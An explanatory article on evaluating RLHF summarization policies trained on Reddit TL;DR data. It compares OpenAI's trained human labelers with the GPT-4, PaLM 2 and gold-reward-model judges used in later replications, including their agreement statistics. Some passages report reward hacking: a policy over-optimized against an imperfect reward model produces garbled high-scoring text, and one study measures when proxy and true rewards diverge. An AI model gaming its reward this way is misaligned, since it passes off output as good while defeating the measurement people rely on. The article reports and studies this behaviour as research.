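# Model judges in place of human raters in replications of summarization RLHF

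## What did people judge in the original summarization experiments?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of outputs. A second model learns to predict which output people will pick, and the language model then learns to write outputs that the second model scores highly. In an influential early demonstration, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts and paid people to compare the results with human-written summaries.

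Other groups have since repeated the experiment or used its task to test new training methods. Most had a language model such as GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 compare the summaries instead of collecting human judgments. How well a model can replace the human raters depends on what the raters did in 2020, which was much more than read two summaries and pick one.

### The task and the training

Many Reddit users end a long post with a one- or two-sentence summary labeled "TL;DR", short for "too long; didn't read". A public dataset contains about three million posts with such summaries. Stiennon and colleagues filtered it to 123,169 posts, keeping only those with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). About two thirds of these posts concern relationships. The TL;DR task is to summarize a post in at most 48 tokens, and the poster's own TL;DR serves as the reference summary.

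At the time, summarization models were more commonly tested on news articles. But the labelers OpenAI hired preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary, so a trained model had little room to improve on simple copying. Reddit posts left more room because copying sentences from them worked badly.

The policy is the model that writes the summaries. It starts as a model already trained to predict text from the internet and books. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to predict the reference summaries token by token, so the resulting SFT model imitates the Reddit authors who wrote them, including the careless ones.

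Next comes the reward model, a copy of the SFT model with a new output layer that gives a single number for a post and a summary. It learns from human comparisons by minimizing

$$\text{loss}(r_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $x$ is the post, $y_w$ the summary the person chose, $y_l$ the one the person rejected, $r_\theta$ the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss shrinks as the chosen summary's score pulls ahead. A lead of one point amounts to a prediction that a labeler will choose that summary 73% of the time. After training, the researchers shifted all scores so that reference summaries averaged zero.

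Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, does the last part. The policy starts as the SFT model, writes a summary, receives a score, and PPO adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring summaries likelier. The quantity PPO maximizes is the score minus a penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

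Here $\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability the policy assigns to summary $y$, and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the SFT model's probability for the same summary. The penalty grows as the policy drifts toward text the SFT model would rarely generate. With $\beta$ at 0.05, it averaged about 0.9 reward points for the final policy with 1.3 billion parameters (1.3B).

The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates the labelers' preferences. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized policies heavily against an earlier version of the reward model, the predicted preference kept rising while the labelers' actual preference fell. One over-trained policy began its summary of a post about taking up gymnastics with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". A high reward therefore doesn't guarantee a good summary, so the final evaluation has to come from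 outside the training loop.

### How the labelers compared two summaries

In an earlier version of the labeling for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI asked for ratings from 1 to 10. Good labelers often used the scale differently from one another, and the scores drifted during training as labelers got used to the policy's changing output. Labelers don't need a shared scale to choose between two summaries of the same post.

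Labelers in the 2019 project also often gave high ratings to summaries the researchers thought were average, according to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's blog post on the 2020 work. For the new project, the researchers decided for themselves what a good summary was, as OpenAI's *Model Card* (2020) states, and then taught that definition to the labelers.

The researchers hired about 80 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labeling services Scale and Lionbridge, and paid them by the hour so that nobody gained by rushing. New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. After judging some of these, they were immediately shown which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept labelers who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and fired the weakest during the project. They also ran a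 shared chat room and office hours, and sometimes discussed disagreements with a labeler on a video call.

For each comparison, the labeler first read the summaries without seeing the post and wrote down what each seemed to say, which Stiennon and colleagues call a "naive interpretation". The labeler then read the post and marked a 9-point scale, from confident that one summary was better to confident that the other was. The order matters because someone who has already read the post fills in a summary's gaps without noticing them.

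One record from the data release for OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020) illustrates the procedure. A driver describes a collision that pushed the car two or three meters across the road. A policy's summary misreported this as "2-3m damage to my car", an error that only someone who had read the post could catch. The reference summary said that the other party was probably speeding and asked how to get an investigation. Before seeing the post, the labeler wrote "Unclear what happened" about the reference and wondered whether fast driving had caused the accident in the policy's summary. After reading the post, the labeler chose the reference, with a confidence of 8.

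The written instructions listed six qualities, with more weight on those nearer the top:

1. Essence: the summary represents the post well.
2. Clarity: a reader can follow it easily.
3. Accuracy: it contains the same information as the post.
4. Purpose: it does the same job as the post, such as asking for advice.
5. Concision: it is short and to the point.
6. Style: it reads like the original.

The instructions gave no rule for trading one quality against another. Labelers were to pick that up through practice and feedback.

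Some pairs of summaries were still hard to judge. Stiennon and colleagues give an example based on a post by a woman who dreads shopping for a wedding dress without her mother and has trouble with her bridal party. One summary covers both worries but says she doubts whether to try on dresses, which she never quite says. The other says only that she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but leaves out most of the post. Four labelers chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one. The ranking of essence above accuracy somewhat favors the majority's choice, but it would be odd to call the other three labelers wrong.

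### The results a replication has to match

The primary measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the policy's summary to its opponent's. In the main evaluation the opponent was the reference summary, so 50% means that labelers found the policy's summaries as good as those the Reddit posters wrote. Every policy generated its most probable text, without random sampling, for posts that had not been used to select models.

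| Policy | Labelers' win rate against reference summaries |
|---|---|
| SFT model about ten times the size of the 1.3B policy | 43% |
| 1.3B policy, human feedback | 61% |
| 6.7B policy, human feedback | about 70% |

These figures are not adjusted for length, and the 6.7B result falls to about 65% with that adjustment. A small policy trained with human feedback beat the references, while a much larger policy trained by imitation lost to them. For policies trained with human feedback, the claim that results improve regularly as models grow rests on only two sizes, 1.3B and 6.7B. The evidence from the reward models is stronger, because they covered seven sizes from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, and each doubling added about 1.8 percentage points of accuracy in predicting human choices.

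Even if we accept the human judgments, the table calls for two cautions. The references are a fairly weak baseline, since Reddit authors were not trying to write the best possible summary. When labelers scored summaries on a 7-point scale, they gave the 6.7B policy full marks for overall quality 45% of the time and the references only 23%. The comparison with supervised learning is also uneven, because the human-feedback policies were trained using many expensive judgments, and OpenAI could not afford to buy an equal amount of labeler time for high-quality demonstrations. The gap between 61% and 43% therefore measures the difference between RLHF and imitation of ordinary Reddit summaries.

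The labelers' standards might also have shifted over the months of the project. To check, the researchers included comparisons between SFT summaries and reference summaries in most batches, and the results stayed roughly constant.

### How far people agreed

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two raters choose the same summary. Stiennon and colleagues left out cases where either rater was indifferent, so two people guessing at random would agree half the time. On the main evaluation, trained labelers working from the same instructions agreed with each other 73% ± 2% of the time and with the researchers 73% ± 3% of the time (margins are one standard error).

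The researchers also had trouble agreeing with one another. They agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs, which were two fairly random samples from a single policy, and about 80% of the easiest, which compared an SFT summary with a reference. Agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed a comparison, so much of the disagreement came from details one reader had missed or weightings that discussion could settle, and less from fixed differences in taste. On training comparisons with enough shared labels, the majority choice of three labelers matched the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeler. The project still mostly collected one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons.

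Agreement also depended on which policy wrote the summaries. The next table shows, for pairs of summaries written by the same policy, how often labelers agreed with each other and how often they agreed with the 6.7B reward model.

| Source of both summaries | Labeler with labeler | Labeler with reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B SFT model | 68.6% ± 1.7% | 70.8% ± 1.8% |
| 6.7B SFT model | 70.8% ± 2.6% | 69.7% ± 1.1% |
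| 6.7B human-feedback policy | 60.4% ± 5.9% | 62.3% ± 2.1% |

In the bottom row, where both summaries come from the strongest policy, people seem to agree less, presumably because fewer pairs contain an obvious mistake. The labelers' figure has a wide margin of error, but the lower agreement is a concern because a rate measured on easy pairs will overstate how well any judge does on harder ones.

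A model judge can't be expected to match individual labelers much more often than another trained labeler does, so these figures set its target at about 73% on pairs like those in the main evaluation. Labelers agree more often on easier pairs and less often on harder ones, so a judge's score means little without a human score on the same comparisons. The reward model column is also a reason for caution, because an automatic scorer had already matched labelers about as often as they matched each other, and training hard against an earlier scorer of the same kind still produced the gymnastics summary.

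Labelers kept their jobs partly by agreeing with the researchers, so the 73% agreement between the two groups partly reflects selection. On one set of pairs from the 1.3B SFT model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% ± 2% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% ± 4% of the time, which suggests the labelers' training had worked about as well as it could. Their judgments reflected OpenAI's idea of a good summary. A model judge that follows the general public's preferences, or its own standard of quality, could disagree with the labelers without being wrong.

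### What the human work cost

Stiennon and colleagues reported that the training set took thousands of labeler hours and significant researcher time to maintain quality. Reinforcement learning for the 6.7B policy took 320 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day). OpenAI released 64,832 of the comparisons, so later groups could train reward models without hiring labelers.

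Evaluation, by contrast, needs new judgments, because a new policy writes new summaries. A more careful replication also costs more to evaluate. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, trained three model sizes with four random seeds each, so they had twelve PPO policies and twelve SFT models to compare with the references. They used GPT-3.5 as the judge. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used GPT-4 for their main summarization results and checked it with a small study of volunteers. Because they had too few raters, only two of the three comparisons got more than one human judgment per item.

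Cost is the obvious explanation for replacing human raters with models. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated that labeling preferences with a language model costs less than a tenth as much as human annotation. They still used human evaluators for the final evaluation, who preferred an RLHF policy's summaries to the references 80% of the time. Other papers kept human raters on a much smaller scale. For *MA-RLHF* (2024), three annotators compared TL;DR summaries from 7B models, with 64% agreement over 50 samples.

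Even with enough money, a later group could not have repeated the experiments exactly. It could copy the six written criteria, but not the months of feedback from particular researchers that taught the labelers how to weigh them. OpenAI also released the weights of its 1.3B policy but not its 6.7B one. Huang and colleagues could therefore compare their own policies with the smaller model, but nobody outside OpenAI could have the larger one summarize new posts for new judges.

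## How did later papers replace the human raters?

Most later papers replaced the labelers with a short script that sends pairs of summaries to a language model and counts its answers. Several of these papers copied or adapted prompts written by Rafailov and colleagues, who had developed direct preference optimization (DPO) and wanted to know whether it produced better summaries than PPO. DPO trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The DPO and PPO policies started from the same SFT model, which the open-source group CarperAI had made by fine-tuning the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on Reddit summaries with trlX, an early RLHF toolkit.

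### From two summaries to a win rate

First, the policy summarizes a set of posts held out from training. The researchers choose a temperature $\tau$, which controls how random the writing is. If $z_i$ is the policy's raw score for token $i$, the probability of writing that token next is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Rafailov and colleagues sampled summaries at temperatures from 0 to 1. Near 0, the policy almost always writes its top-scoring token, and at 1 it samples from the probabilities it learned. At 0, GPT-4 preferred PPO's summaries to the reference summaries about 57% of the time and DPO's about 61%. At high temperatures, PPO could do as badly as the base GPT-J model, so a badly chosen temperature can erase all the gains from training.

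The script then pairs each summary with an opponent, usually the reference summary for the same post. It randomly labels one A and the other B, because judges can favor one label or position, and inserts the post and both summaries into a prompt. Rafailov and colleagues told GPT-4 to write one sentence comparing the summaries and then, on a new line, only the letter of the better one.

In one published example, a 17-year-old wants to make up for being ungrateful to their parents. The DPO summary asked what to do for the parents' birthdays and Christmas. It was compared with a PPO summary that used the phrase "make them happy" twice. GPT-4 chose the DPO summary and wrote that the PPO summary "seems repetitive and less clear". The script keeps only the letter of GPT-4's choice, looks up which policy it stood for, and records a win or a loss.

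The win rate is the average of these results. With $n$ independent comparisons and a win rate $w$, its standard error is $\sqrt{w(1-w)/n}$. Near 50%, that is about 7 percentage points for 50 posts, 1.6 for 1,000 and 0.6 for 6,000. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) used 50 randomly drawn posts and repeated the draw five times, which gives a standard error of about 3 points if we treat the draws as independent. The standard error covers only the random selection of posts, so using more posts does not correct a judge's consistent errors.

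Papers also handle ties differently. A prompt that accepts only A or B forces a choice, whereas *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization* let the judge answer "E" for equal. *West-of-N* (2024), which tested reward models trained on synthetic preferences, showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders and counted a draw if its preference changed with the order.

*Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (Choi, Chae and colleagues, 2024) introduced MPO, which trains a model to prefer its own most probable summaries to its random ones. The paper compared MPO with the SFT model and dropped pairs in which both had written identical text. When both used beam search, which tracks several candidate summaries and returns the most probable, this left 5,376 comparisons out of about 6,550 test posts. MPO won 59.4% of those comparisons. Counting each dropped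 pair as half a win would lower that to about 57.7%. The way the models generated text made a bigger difference, since MPO won only 51.3% when both took the most probable token at each step.

### What the prompts asked for

Rafailov and colleagues tested two prompts with GPT-4. In the simple prompt, S, they asked which summary "does a better job of summarizing the most important points" in the forum post. In the concise prompt, C, they added "without including unimportant or irrelevant details" to the question, followed by "A good summary is both precise and concise." GPT-4 favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did when given S, so they wrote C and used it for their main results.

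These few extra words changed which method looked better. In a check against human volunteers, GPT-4 compared DPO summaries directly with PPO summaries, and DPO won 47% of the time under S and 54% under C.

Huang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a version of C that kept the question and the clause about irrelevant details but replaced the sentence about being precise and concise with "Judge based on accuracy, coverage, and coherence." This gave the judge more to check and weakened the instruction to value brevity. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) used C's question with a much newer judge, GPT-5.1, and added a standing instruction to be "a strict evaluator for summarization quality" and not to speculate about which model wrote what.

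*Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization* had GPT-4o assess summaries for relevance, coherence, consistency and fluency. The prompt also mentioned penalties for redundancy and invented facts, and it called the Reddit post "an article".

Of the six criteria OpenAI gave its labelers, S covers essence, and C adds concision. Neither prompt explicitly requires factual accuracy, although "precise" in C might suggest it. GPT-4 may well penalize an error such as "2-3m damage to my car" anyway, but under S that standard would come from GPT-4, not from the researchers. Huang and colleagues' prompt covers essence, clarity, accuracy and part of concision. None of these prompts covers whether the summary serves the same purpose as the post, such as asking for advice, or whether it reads like the original.

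A longer prompt could add the missing criteria, but the order of reading would still differ. The labelers read the summaries before the post, whereas Rafailov and colleagues' template puts the post first. A person who already knows the story can overlook gaps in a summary. Whether a language model does the same is an open question, but the prompt does nothing to prevent it. The S and C prompts also don't ask for a confidence rating or include worked examples in place of the labelers' training.

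Researchers have written fuller instructions when they wanted a language model to label training data. The labeling prompt in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality separately. Its definition of accuracy includes not mixing up people, a common failure in summaries of posts about relationships. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) combined a task description, principles supplied by the user, and a few worked examples, sometimes with reasoning. They then had people correct the labels that a reward model flagged as suspect, and reported matching fully human labeling with 6–7% of the human effort. An evaluation prompt could include the same material, so the technology doesn't require the one-paragraph format.

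### Judges and opponents across papers

The papers also differ in what they compare their policies with. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) and *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) used the reference summaries, as Rafailov and colleagues did, and the 2025 paper used the whole test split. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) compared its policies with the SFT model they started from.

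*Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) is unclear about the opponent. The text describes a comparison between the initial and trained models, but the heading above the results names the reference as the opponent. The heading is more plausible because the results include a score of 48.5% for the SFT model, and comparing the initial model with itself would tell us nothing.

| Paper | Model judge | Opponent | Details of the comparison |
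|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-4 (gpt-4-0314) | Reference | C prompt; test split; volunteers checked the judge |
| *West-of-N* | GPT-4 | SFT model or another trained policy | 1,000 test posts for the comparisons between trained policies |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Reference | Modified C prompt; validation split; no human check |
| Choi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | SFT or DPO policy | Prompt from Rafailov and colleagues; 5,332 to 6,061 test posts; no human check |
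| *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* | GPT-4 | Reference | Summaries of at most 50 tokens |
| *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* | GPT-4o (gpt-4o-2024-05-13) | Another model's summary | Four criteria; 50 posts, drawn five times; temperature 0.5 |
| *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* | GPT-4 | SFT model | A prompt for Reddit summaries |
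| *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* | GPT-4 | Reference, according to the results heading | Policies with 2.8B parameters |

Choi and colleagues ran a human study on 100 posts to test AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency, rather than GPT-3.5's choices. "Human evaluation" in a paper therefore doesn't always mean that people checked the model judge.

Three of the four 2026 papers in the table still named GPT-4, first released in 2023, as the judge. Using the same older model doesn't by itself make results comparable, because "GPT-4" covers several versions, and only a dated name such as gpt-4-0314 identifies a specific version.

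### ROUGE and gold reward models

ROUGE, an older substitute for human raters, measures how many words a summary shares with the reference. The variant ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. If that series has $\ell$ words, the summary $c$ words and the reference $r$ words, the usual score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\ell}{c+r}$$

Only a word-for-word copy of the reference summary gets a perfect ROUGE score, so ROUGE can't show that a policy writes better summaries than the Reddit authors, the main claim in 2020. Scores can also fall after training that makes people like the summaries more. Choi and colleagues measured a ROUGE-L of 26.7 out of 100 for CarperAI's SFT model and 23.6 for its PPO policy, even though the PPO policy had learned from human preferences. Rafailov and colleagues started from the same SFT model and found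 that GPT-4 preferred PPO summaries to the SFT model's.

ROUGE makes more sense for SFT models, which are trained to imitate the reference summaries. Huang and colleagues used it to evaluate their SFT models and found that scores rose with model size.

Other papers evaluate with a "gold" reward model, usually larger than the one used in training. The policy wins when its summary scores higher than the reference summary. Because the gold model scores each summary separately, the order of the summaries can't affect the result, and there is no written answer to interpret.

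Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter gold model, for their smaller policies. Skywork first chose the better summary in each pair from the SFT model. The researchers trained a smaller proxy reward model on those choices, trained the policy against the proxy, and then had Skywork compare the policy's summaries with the reference summaries.

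This setup is good for studying reward hacking, in which a policy learns to exploit the proxy's mistakes. Skywork's preferences count as the truth by definition, so the researchers can see exactly when the proxy's score and the true score diverge. However, no person chose between summaries at any stage. The researchers also picked each method's training settings by its gold-model win rate on the evaluation posts, which tends to inflate all the final numbers.

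*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) used the same gold model, Skywork, and built on the code by Huang and colleagues. Its PPO policy won 59.6% of comparisons against the reference summaries, and its best new method won 71.7%. The first figure is close to the 61% win rate that OpenAI's labelers gave the 1.3B policy in 2020, but it only measures how often Skywork scored the policy's summaries higher, and the policy was trained on Skywork's own preference labels.

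### Why win rates from different papers share no scale

Ono and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the choice of judge can change whether a policy appears better or worse than the Reddit users who wrote the reference summaries, because they evaluated the same trained 1B policies with several judges. Their new method, SignCert-PO, gives less weight to training updates that a small change in the reward model would reverse. The resulting policy's win rate against the references was 60.0% with Skywork as the judge, 78.5% with GPT-4.1 Nano and 43.7% with Google's Gemma 3 27B.

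The choice of judge can also create or hide an effect of model size. In their main results, Ono and colleagues reported SignCert-PO win rates of 60.0% for the 1B policy, judged by Skywork, and 72.0% for the 2.8B policy, judged by GPT-4.1 Nano. When GPT-4.1 Nano judged both, the 1B policy scored higher, at 78.5%, so the main results aren't evidence that scale helps. The single-judge comparison isn't a clean test of size either, because the two policies learned from labels made by different models.

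Changing the opponent causes a similar problem. Suppose a policy beats its SFT model 60% of the time. To estimate how the policy would do against the references, we also need the SFT model's win rate against them. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* reported 48.5% for a 2.8B-parameter Pythia SFT model, if its heading is right, with GPT-4 as judge. Ono and colleagues reported 25.2% for one of the same size, with GPT-4.1 Nano as judge.

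If score differences determine the odds of a win, as the reward model's loss function assumes, we can multiply the odds of the two comparisons:

$$\frac{w_{\text{ref}}}{1-w_{\text{ref}}} = \frac{w_{\text{SFT}}}{1-w_{\text{SFT}}} \times \frac{s}{1-s}$$

Here $w_{\text{SFT}}$ and $w_{\text{ref}}$ are the policy's win rates against the SFT model and the references, and $s$ is the SFT model's win rate against the references. A 60% win rate against the SFT model then converts to about 59% against the references if $s$ is 48.5%, but 34% if $s$ is 25.2%.

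Even papers that use the same opponent and name the same judge differ in other settings. Several capped summaries at 50 to 63 tokens, while *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization* allowed 128, which lets a policy cover far more of the post.

Matching numbers can also be misleading. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* reported 57.3% for PPO and 61.2% for DPO, almost exactly what Rafailov and colleagues found with a model about twice as large. Unless both papers used the same judge version, prompt and sampling settings, we can't infer from this agreement whether the smaller policies wrote equally good summaries.

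Comparisons within a paper are safer, because the same judge scores every method. When Ono and colleagues replaced Skywork with Gemma as the judge, the win rates fell but all five reinforcement learning methods kept their order. Most of the gaps were large, though. The closest two methods were 6.6 points apart under Skywork and only 3.2 under Gemma, less than the 3.8-point standard deviation between training runs for one of them.

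## How often did model judges agree with people?

Rafailov and colleagues had volunteers judge some of the same summary pairs as GPT-4. From 593 human judgments, they concluded that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Anyone who reuses their judge without checking it again is relying on this result.

### How the volunteers judged

The 25 volunteers were Stanford students, recent graduates and visitors, mostly in computer science. Each compared 25 pairs of summaries in an online survey. One summary in each pair came from PPO at temperature 0, PPO's best setting with GPT-4 as the judge. The other came from DPO at temperature 0.25, the SFT model at temperature 0.25, or PPO at temperature 1. The researchers chose these three to cover good, middling and poor summaries.

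Two volunteers judged each of the 150 DPO pairs and each of the 100 pairs with PPO at temperature 1, but only one judged each of the 125 SFT pairs. One volunteer's answers arrived too late to include, and the researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers, about 1% of the total. The late survey removed 25 judgments from the DPO matchup and none from the others, which suggests that each volunteer worked on a single matchup. If so, eleven people judged DPO, eight judged PPO at temperature 1, and five judged the SFT model.

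The volunteers had none of the training that OpenAI gave its labelers, and the survey showed the post above the summaries. In one survey item, a woman writes that she is embarrassed by her boyfriend's "toy room" of games and action figures, and one of the summaries gives his age as 30. The post as printed in the survey never mentions his age, so a volunteer could reasonably treat the number as invented. But the policies also received each post's title, and Reddit titles often include ages, so the age may have been correct.

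The survey question used the wording of the simple prompt, S, so it didn't ask volunteers to value concision. They were therefore answering a slightly different question from the one GPT-4 answered under the concise prompt, C.

| Policy compared with PPO at temperature 0 | Human judgments | GPT-4 (S) with people | GPT-4 (C) with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 272 | 70% | 67% | 65% |
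| SFT model, temperature 0.25 | 122 | 77% | 79% | not measured |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 199 | 86% | 85% | 87% |

The last column covers only pairs that two people judged, at most 125 for DPO and 100 for PPO at temperature 1. Its standard errors are therefore about 4 percentage points for DPO and 3 for PPO.

None of the matchups included a reference summary, so the volunteers never checked GPT-4 on the comparison behind the paper's main results.

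### Agreement when one side usually wins

Under prompt C, GPT-4 agreed with people on 67% of the DPO judgments and 85% of the judgments of PPO at temperature 1. The higher rate doesn't show that GPT-4 was much better at judging the PPO pairs. The volunteers preferred the temperature-0 summary in 83% of those judgments, so a judge that always picked that summary without reading the text would have agreed with them only two points less often than GPT-4 did.

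Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. It compares the observed agreement rate $p_o$ with the rate $p_e$ that we would expect if two raters kept their overall win rates but chose independently of each other:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = hg + (1-h)(1-g)$$

Here $h$ is the share of comparisons in which the human chooses a given policy, such as DPO, and $g$ is the share in which the judge chooses that same policy. Kappa is 1 when the human and the judge always agree, and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by choosing independently.

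In the DPO matchup, people chose DPO 58% of the time and GPT-4 chose it 54% of the time under C. Independent choices would agree on $0.58 \times 0.54 + 0.42 \times 0.46 \approx 0.506$ of the pairs, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.67 - 0.506}{1 - 0.506} \approx 0.33$$

The same calculation for the other matchups, using the rounded percentages that Rafailov and colleagues published, gives these values:

| Policy compared with PPO at temperature 0 | GPT-4 (S) with people | GPT-4 (C) with people | People with each other |
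|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| SFT model, temperature 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.56 | not measured |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

Under C, GPT-4's raw agreement rose 18 points, but its kappa rose only from 0.33 to 0.40. Most of the apparent improvement came from chance agreement, which was higher because the temperature-1 summary was rarely the better one. The volunteers' own kappa nearly doubled, so they were better at recognizing the few pairs in which it was.

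Kappa depends on how we label the choices, and the table labels them by policy. If we labeled them by position instead (A or B, in random order), chance agreement would be 50% in every matchup, and GPT-4's kappa for PPO at temperature 1 would rise to 0.70. Labeling by policy is stricter because it discounts the agreement a judge could reach just by favoring the policy that usually wins. Kappa is also more sensitive to small changes in raw agreement when one policy wins most of the time. One extra percentage point of agreement adds about 0.04 to GPT-4's kappa in the PPO matchup but only 0.02 in the DPO matchup.

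Newer judges show the same gap between raw agreement and kappa. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts compared a trained model with a reference model on each of 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts' majority choice 75.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9%, but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27.

### Is GPT-4 as good as another person?

On the DPO pairs, GPT-4 agreed with a volunteer slightly more often than a second volunteer did, by two percentage points under C and five under S. On the pairs with PPO at temperature 1, it agreed slightly less often, by two points under C and one under S. The gap on the PPO pairs looks larger when measured by kappa, which was 0.40 between GPT-4 and a volunteer and 0.54 between two volunteers.

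The study is too small to resolve these differences. If we treat the rates as independent, the standard error of the difference between GPT-4's agreement rate and the volunteers' is around 5 points in either matchup. GPT-4 could therefore agree with people about ten points less often than another person would, or somewhat more often. It is plausible that GPT-4 is about as good as another rater, but 24 people and a few hundred judgments are too few to establish it.

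Human agreement may also have been a low standard for comparison. The volunteers agreed with each other on 65% of the DPO pairs, compared with 73% for OpenAI's trained labelers on the main 2020 evaluation. The volunteers may have agreed less because they had less training, or because the pairs were harder, since both summaries came from policies that had learned from human preferences. OpenAI's trained labelers also seemed to agree less often when both summaries came from the strongest policy. We can't separate the two explanations because trained labelers and volunteers didn't rate the same pairs.

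A second problem is that agreement between people isn't a ceiling for a judge. Suppose each person picks the summary that most people would prefer with probability $a$, and their errors are independent. Two people then agree with probability

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

If two labelers agree with each other 73% of the time, each chooses the majority's favorite about 84% of the time. A judge that always chose the majority's favorite would therefore agree with an individual labeler about 84% of the time.

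That is the optimistic case, in which every pair is equally hard. If people were unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, even a perfect judge would agree with them only 73% of the time. OpenAI's data point toward the higher figure, because pooling three labels brought Stiennon and colleagues' labelers closer to the researchers' choices. Pooling would not have helped if labelers had been choosing at random on all the pairs they disagreed about. A model judge that matched a trained labeler's 73% would be a decent substitute for one labeler, but it could still fall well short of the best possible judge.

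Outside summarization, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) report in *Opening LLM Judges* that people agreed with each other 64.6% of the time on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers. A small classifier that read model judges' internal activations matched the human labels 75.6% of the time.

Many studies compare a judge with the majority vote of several people, which makes the judge look better than a comparison with individuals would. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) found higher agreement between models and the majority than between pairs of people, and cautioned that the majority vote removes some of each person's noise. In the same simple model, with $a$ at 84%, a fourth labeler as good as the other three would agree with any one of them 73% of the time and with their majority 79% of the time. A model judge that was only as good as the people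 would therefore appear six points better if its agreement with the majority were compared with their agreement with each other.

### PaLM 2 on the 2020 labels

Researchers can also test a judge without recruiting anyone by running it on comparisons that OpenAI's labelers already made. Lee and colleagues did this to find a good way of labeling training data with Google's PaLM 2. They took a 15% sample of the training comparisons and kept only those in which the labeler was highly confident (a rating of 1, 2, 8 or 9 on the 9-point scale), which left 3,000 to 4,000 pairs.

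The researchers asked PaLM 2 which of the two summaries was better and read off the probabilities it assigned to the answers "1" and "2". They repeated the question with the summaries swapped, averaged the results, and counted the likelier summary as PaLM 2's choice. These are the agreement rates for the largest version of the model:

| Prompt | Agreement with the 2020 labels |
|---|---|
| Short question | 76.1% |
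| Short question, with reasoning before the answer | 77.5% |
| Detailed instructions | 77.4% |
| Detailed instructions, with reasoning before the answer | 78.0% |
| Detailed instructions and eight worked examples | 69.8% |

Reasoning and detailed instructions each raised agreement slightly. With about 3,500 pairs, each rate has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points, so the order of the top three prompts is uncertain. Adding eight worked examples lowered agreement by more than seven points. To check whether the examples were badly chosen, Lee and colleagues tried ten different single examples with the short question, and none did better than using no example. A few solved comparisons in the prompt didn't help PaLM 2 the way practice comparisons with feedback helped OpenAI's labelers.

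The judge's size mattered more than the prompt. With the best prompt, the large version agreed with the labels 78.0% of the time, the small version 73.8%, and the extra-small version 62.7%.

Lee and colleagues compared the 78% with the 73–77% agreement among people in the 2020 project and judged that PaLM 2 performed well. But the human figures included difficult pairs that the confidence filter would have removed. Stiennon and colleagues set each labeler's high-confidence threshold at the point above which they expected that labeler to agree with the researchers 80% of the time. These thresholds differ from Lee and colleagues' fixed cutoffs, but 80% is probably a fairer human figure to compare with the 78%.

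The replication by Huang and colleagues suggests how much the filter could matter. Their 6.9B reward model matched 69% of the 2020 validation labels overall. It matched 70% to 80% at the four confidence levels that Lee and colleagues kept, but only 58% to 67% at the levels in between. PaLM 2 would very likely also have scored below 78% on an unfiltered sample, although it was a prompted judge rather than a reward model.

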